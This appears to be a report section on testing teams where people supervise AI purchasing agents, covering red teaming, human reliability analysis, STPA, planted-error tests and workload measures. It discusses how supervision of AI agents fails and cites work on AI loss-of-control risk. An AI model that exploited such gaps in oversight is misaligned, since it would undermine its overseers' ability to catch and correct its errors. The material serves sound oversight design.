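In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail. They might withhold information from one agent, give two agents conflicting goals, add a malfunctioning agent or shut off a tool. All of these still work with people in the team, and testers can also create failures that involve those people. The manager could be unreachable when a quote is about to expire, or the engineer could contradict the manager's instructions.

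The main precaution is not to tell people beforehand which cases contain a problem. One test proposed in the 2025 report measures how long a supply-chain manager takes to trace a disastrous production plan back to a single wrong number. This is a useful test of the system's records, but the manager already knows that something is wrong, whereas at work they would first have to notice. The 2026 report suggests mixing known errors into reviewers' ordinary work, which comes closer to testing whether people notice problems.

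Capability benchmarks work well for choosing agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that testers identify the abilities each role needs, measure them, and then check whether the scores hold up under harder conditions. For an agent that reads sales charts, for example, testers should vary the scales, number formats and image quality.

An agent's score when working alone is a poor guide to how much it will need from a person. The two systems in the READY results were almost equally accurate alone, but one needed noticeably more human review. In *Collaborative Gym*, an agent that finished nearly every travel plan alone finished far fewer with a simulated user. Testing the people alone would not solve this either, since Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at a task is different from skill at working with AI.

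### When real people have to take part

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences. People can join as follows.

| Stage | Conditions | The human part |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Simplified scenarios | Simulated users, with a few real people for comparison |
| Sandbox | Realistic limits but no effect on the outside world | Real supervisors with a normal workload |
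| Pilot | Limited real use with extra safeguards | Real supervisors making decisions that matter |
| Full deployment | Normal use with monitoring | Regular checks as people learn, tire and leave |

Real supervisors should join by the sandbox stage at the latest, because that is the last stage where a missed error harms nobody. They need enough time there to get used to the agents and sit through uneventful sessions, since a short demonstration won't reveal approval fatigue.

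A sandbox cannot reproduce the pressure of spending real money, so a pilot is still necessary. But Reid and colleagues warn that the closer supervision common in pilots can hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. In the earlier queueing example, a manager was far busier with six agents than with two, so a successful pilot with two agents would be poor evidence for a deployment with six. The company should reach the planned number of agents before the pilot ends, while it can still reverse the decision.

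The 2026 report lists open problems in testing multi-agent systems, and adding people to the team makes several of them harder. Testers already struggle to decide what counts as part of a system, and a manager's phone call to a supplier may fall outside it. Agents adapt to each other during a test, and people adapt to the agents as well. Organisations rarely share records of failures they catch internally, and those records would include many cases in which a supervisor prevented harm.

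Another open problem is how to approve a system when nobody can list everything it might do. Reid and colleagues suggest building up evidence about an agent over time, as with an apprentice, although an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be answerable for its actions. In a hybrid team, that evidence is partly about the people. Reid and colleagues point out that changing an agent's prompt effectively creates a different agent to test. Replacing the purchasing manager could change the team just as much. A company cannot repeat every test whenever someone leaves, so it should test the team with several managers from the start to find out how much the results depend on who is in charge.

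## Which methods from the study of human error are needed as well?

Testers can use four methods from safety engineering and psychology to assess how well the people in a hybrid team perform: human reliability analysis, system-theoretic process analysis, planted errors scored with signal detection theory, and measures of situation awareness and workload.

Tests built for agents usually record whether a task succeeded, which reveals little about the human supervisor. If the purchasing agents get 92% of orders right, a manager who approves every order unread also gets 92% right, and careful review could improve only the other 8%.

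Testing routine work can even favour the wrong design. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research finding that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but worsens the out-of-the-loop problem. A purchasing system that shows the manager very little might therefore perform best on ordinary orders but worst when the agents fail.

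### Estimating how often people err

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will fail at a particular task. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the field to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain presented in 1962. Swain's group first collected data mainly to make the assembly of nuclear weapons more reliable, then adapted the method to nuclear power plants.

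An analyst divides the work into steps, gives each step an error probability, and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure, stress and experience. A simplified descendant of THERP, called SPAR-H, has five steps in the guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator:

1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both.
2. Rate the conditions that affect performance.
3. Adjust the starting error probability for those conditions.
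4. Allow for dependence, which is the effect of one error on the chance of the next.
5. Apply a minimum value, so that the estimate does not become unrealistically small.

Boring gives 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as the usual range of error rates for skilled actions. Suppose an analyst starts at 1 in 100 for the purchasing manager's check of a quantity, then judges that hurry doubles the risk and a cluttered screen multiplies it by five. The analyst would then estimate that the manager misses 10% of wrong quantities.

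### When a second reviewer adds little

Suppose an AI reviewer checks each order before the manager does, and also misses 10% of errors. If the two err independently, both miss 1% of errors. THERP has a formula for cases where they don't:

chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed = d + (1 − d) × k

Here k is the second reviewer's usual miss rate, and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). THERP sets d at 0.05 for low dependence, so the manager misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%, of the errors that got past the AI reviewer. The AI reviewer misses 10% of all errors, so 1.45% get past both.

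| Dependence | d | Manager misses what the AI missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 5% | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 50% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 10% |

At high dependence, more than five times as many errors get through as the calculation for independent reviewers predicts.

The values of d are little more than educated guesses. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook documented no basis for them and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. Yang and Park estimated d from students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. Their estimates for the eight pairs of tasks they present ranged from about 20% to 100%, so even the lowest exceeded THERP's moderate level. These estimates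 are rough because each depends on only one or two cases in which both tasks failed. Pairs of tasks that no student failed together would have given lower values.

Analysts usually choose the level of dependence by judgement. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that dependence between larger tasks comes from mindset, when someone misunderstands the situation and the misunderstanding persists. A long delay or a change of crew may not correct the misunderstanding, because a whole organisation can share it. New information can correct it if the person revises their understanding instead of explaining the information away.

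In one of Whaley and Kelly's examples, a relief valve opened at a nuclear plant during a shutdown and drained about 2,000 gallons of coolant. The operators stopped the leak within 17 minutes. Analysts then asked what would have happened if the operators had disbelieved the falling water level. Whaley and Kelly treat the operators' next task as independent of that error, because the pumps would have started to fail and set off alarms that would have made the operators reassess the situation.

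In the purchasing department, an engineer's test of a sample seal would count as new information, but a second look at the supplier summary that the AI reviewer used would not.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that benchmarks should measure how often a person and an AI miss the same hazard, since an AI of modest ability can still catch what a person overlooks. In its example, a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an assistant finds 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 6% of hazards. But if the researcher works after the assistant and dependence between their misses is high, both miss 18%, barely better than the 20% the researcher misses alone. If dependence is complete, both miss 30%, so the researcher would do better alone.

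Experience with human double checks suggests that independence is hard to achieve. The article *checking is important for everyday life* (2024), from the consultancy Human Reliability, describes a study of nurses by Westbrook and colleagues. The nurses followed mandatory double-checking rules more than 90% of the time, but made independent checks for only 1% of the medicines they gave. Where double-checking was mandatory, it had no significant association with medication errors. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) found similar problems at a British nuclear operator. Two-person checks had become a superficial routine, some staff assumed that someone else would spot any error, and people hesitated to challenge a senior colleague.

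### Why the old tables do not fit

THERP's tables describe tasks such as pressing buttons and turning switches. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) criticises the standard methods because they model one operator carrying out a predefined task, and because they treat stress and workload as fixed multipliers although both change during an event. A supervisor of AI agents, by contrast, has to decide what to check.

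The starting values would also have been far too low for the programmers in the silent-defect experiment, who failed to resolve 61% of the defects. An analyst would have to multiply a starting value of 1% by about 60 to get that figure. Swain himself told Boring that the tables were "not written in stone" and was disappointed that so little research had been done to improve them.

The dependence formula is still useful if a company supplies its own numbers. Suppose testers plant 1,000 errors and the AI reviewer misses 100 of them. The manager, who misses 10% of errors when working without the AI's report, misses 40 of those 100. Rearranging the formula gives the degree of dependence:

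d = (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.33

This is between moderate and high. It does not prove that the AI's report misled the manager, because the 100 errors may have been hard for anyone to spot. Testers could check this by giving the same 100 errors to managers who have not seen the report. If those managers also miss about 40, hiding the report will not help, and the company needs a check that uses different evidence.

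### Tracing unsafe decisions to their causes

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely errors are once analysts have identified them. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, helps analysts find others. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller gives commands, receives feedback, and acts on its own understanding of the situation, which may be wrong. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes, so a single diagram can cover the whole purchasing department.

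The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A leaking valve that floods the pump room is a loss. An order for valves whose seals the factory's cleaner destroys is a hazard, because no harm has happened yet.
2. Draw the control structure. The manager sends goals, approvals and holds to the orchestrator, which instructs the purchasing agents, which deal with suppliers. Reports come back the other way.
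3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

This table takes the manager's command to hold an order through the last two steps.

| Unsafe use of the command | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The manager does not hold an order with the wrong seal | The approval prompt gives the price and quantity but not the seal |
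| The manager holds a sound order until the quote expires | A warning about another order appears next to this one |
| The manager holds the order after it has gone to the supplier | The agent sends orders in seconds, but the manager's screen updates every five minutes |
| The manager lifts the hold before the engineer has answered | The orchestrator marks a question "resolved" once it has been sent |

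In all four cases the manager acts sensibly on false beliefs about the agents' work, so telling the manager to be more careful would change little. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that timing and duration errors may be especially hard to prevent where AI acts faster than its human controllers.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from the parts of a system. Analysts list the ways each part could fail and the effect of each failure. They often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. For example, if an agent could misread a price and the analysts rate that failure 5, 4 and 3, its score is 60. They deal with the failures with the highest scores first. FMEA suits single failures, such as the supplier database going offline.

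A part-by-part analysis can overlook losses that occur even though every part works as designed. In the case of the $9,999 orders, both agents and the manager are doing their jobs, so it might find nothing wrong. An analyst using STPA would treat the approval threshold as a command and ask what feedback the manager would need to see that several small orders belong together.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to AI systems and derives the requirement that oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If oversight falls short, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. In the purchasing department, before letting agents send orders that they previously only drafted, the company would have to check whether the manager could still hold an order in time.

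*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used STPA on algorithms in the public sector. The full method was too complex for the participants, so the researchers asked them to focus on mapping the system and then used the maps in their own analysis. They suggest examining failures such as human safeguards that break down under the pressures of daily work.

STPA does not estimate how likely the problems it identifies are. Its results also depend on the diagram, so if nobody mentions that the manager sometimes changes orders by telephone, the analysis will not include those changes. The causes it identifies are hypotheses. To learn whether a manager misses the wrong seal when the prompt omits it, testers have to give managers such an order to review.

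### Planting errors

Seeded faults are errors that testers plant in material under review. Because the testers know where the errors are, they can count how many a reviewer finds. In the purchasing department, testers would copy real orders, change a quantity, seal or bank account in some of them, and mix the copies into the manager's normal queue. A separate safeguard would stop the copies from reaching a supplier.

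Testers also need to count how often the manager rejects a correct order, because a manager who rejected every order would catch every fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends including true but surprising statements among the errors. In the manager's test, these could be correct orders that look odd, such as an unusually large one that the factory needs.

Signal detection theory uses both counts to distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell faulty work from sound work, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they object:

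sensitivity = z(share of faulty orders stopped) − z(share of sound orders stopped)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of faulty orders stopped) + z(share of sound orders stopped)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. A lower criterion means that the person objects more readily. Here are three invented managers:

| | Manager A | Manager B | Manager C |
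|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty orders stopped | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Sound orders stopped | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 1.68 | 1.64 | 2.90 |
| Criterion | 0 | −0.82 | 0.61 |

B catches the most faults because B objects more readily, but B is no better than A at telling faulty orders from sound ones. C is much better at this than either. If 10 of every 1,000 orders are faulty, B stops one or two more faulty orders than A, but also about 300 more sound ones. C catches as many faults as A and stops only about 20 sound orders.

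The best criterion depends on what each kind of error costs. If a missed fault costs $5,000 and a needless hold costs $50, the manager should object whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%. A company can lower the criterion by telling managers to be stricter, but it usually has to give them better evidence or training to raise their sensitivity.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models acting as overseers, explains that a reviewer's overall accuracy can rise because they see faults more clearly or because they have become more suspicious, and the score alone doesn't show which. An AI recommendation can also change how much evidence people consider sufficient, even when their overall performance stays the same (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026).

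### How many errors, and how rare

Showing that a manager rarely misses errors takes a large test. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the manager misses fewer than 1% of errors. A manager who misses exactly 1% still has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of catching 100 in a row, and that chance falls below 5% only at 299 in a row. The manager therefore has to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss. If the manager misses one, the test needs about 470 planted errors in total.

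The result covers only the kinds of error that the testers planted, so a manager who catches 300 wrong quantities may still miss a wrong seal.

Planted faults also need to be rare for the test to resemble normal work. If 2% of orders contain one, the manager has to review 15,000 orders to encounter 300 faults. At five minutes per order, that takes 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks. Planting a fault in every second order would cut this to 50 hours, but people detect failures better when failures are common, so the test would probably overstate how well the manager detects faults in normal work. A company could settle for showing that the manager misses fewer than 10% of faults, which requires the manager to catch 29 planted faults without a miss. At the 2% rate, that takes about three weeks.

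People may also check more carefully when they know or suspect that they are being tested, like the programmer in the silent-defect experiment who began to suspect a trap. Testers can tell staff that they sometimes plant errors, without revealing when. If they keep planting errors indefinitely, the extra alertness becomes part of normal work and may prevent harm, but the measured miss rate would no longer apply if the planting stopped.

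How the company uses the results matters too. A manager who expects punishment for each miss can protect themselves by objecting to more orders, which would make them more like B than C. Watson and Sides warn that organisations tend to see checking as simple, so they blame a failed check on the person's competence or the workplace culture when the cause may be a badly designed task.

### What the supervisor knows

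A miss rate measures how often someone misses errors, but not why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the questions of whether the evidence was available in time, whether the overseer noticed it, and how they interpreted it. Measures of situation awareness can help distinguish these possibilities. Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

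Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests all three. As *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes it, the tester pauses the task, blanks the screen and asks factual questions. Endsley used it in simulated air battles, asking people about their own position, heading and altitude and about the enemy, according to *AI Awareness* (2025). In the purchasing department, testers could stop a simulated afternoon at random moments and ask the manager:

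- Which suppliers have replied? (perceiving)
- Is any agent working from an outdated delivery date? (understanding)
- Which quote will expire before an agent can use it? (projecting)

The testers then compare the answers with the system's records. If a manager knows which suppliers have replied but not which quote is about to expire, they may need a display that shows deadlines. Training them to read the existing display more carefully would not help much.

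SAGAT's interruptions make it impractical in live work, and its questions may teach people what to watch for. It also tests memory, but a manager who has forgotten a deadline may still know where to look it up. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) explores using bodily signals to avoid the interruptions, but in the silent-defect experiment, eye and heart measurements did not reliably separate success from failure.

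Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks for ten ratings after a task and combines them:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Suppose a manager's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply, which gives a score of 21. If the manager then stops checking delivery dates, the work feels easier, so the demand rating falls to 6 and the score rises to 27, although the manager now knows less. Self-ratings have the same weakness as the programmers' confidence in code with silent defects, because people cannot take account of a problem they have not noticed.

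### How hard the work feels

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The standard version weights the six ratings by how important each was to the person. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) used an unweighted version with real reactor operators.

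These ratings are good evidence of how the work feels, which can help a company decide how many agents to give each manager. The individual ratings can also indicate what to fix. High time pressure suggests that too many requests arrive at once, while high frustration with little time pressure might mean that the prompts are unclear. The performance rating, however, is only the person's opinion of their own success.

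A manager's workload score may drop after a redesign because the new screen makes the evidence easier to find, or because the manager has started trusting the agents and stopped looking. According to Boring, workload and awareness data often do not translate directly into error rates. Testers would therefore have to plant errors before and after the redesign to tell which had happened.
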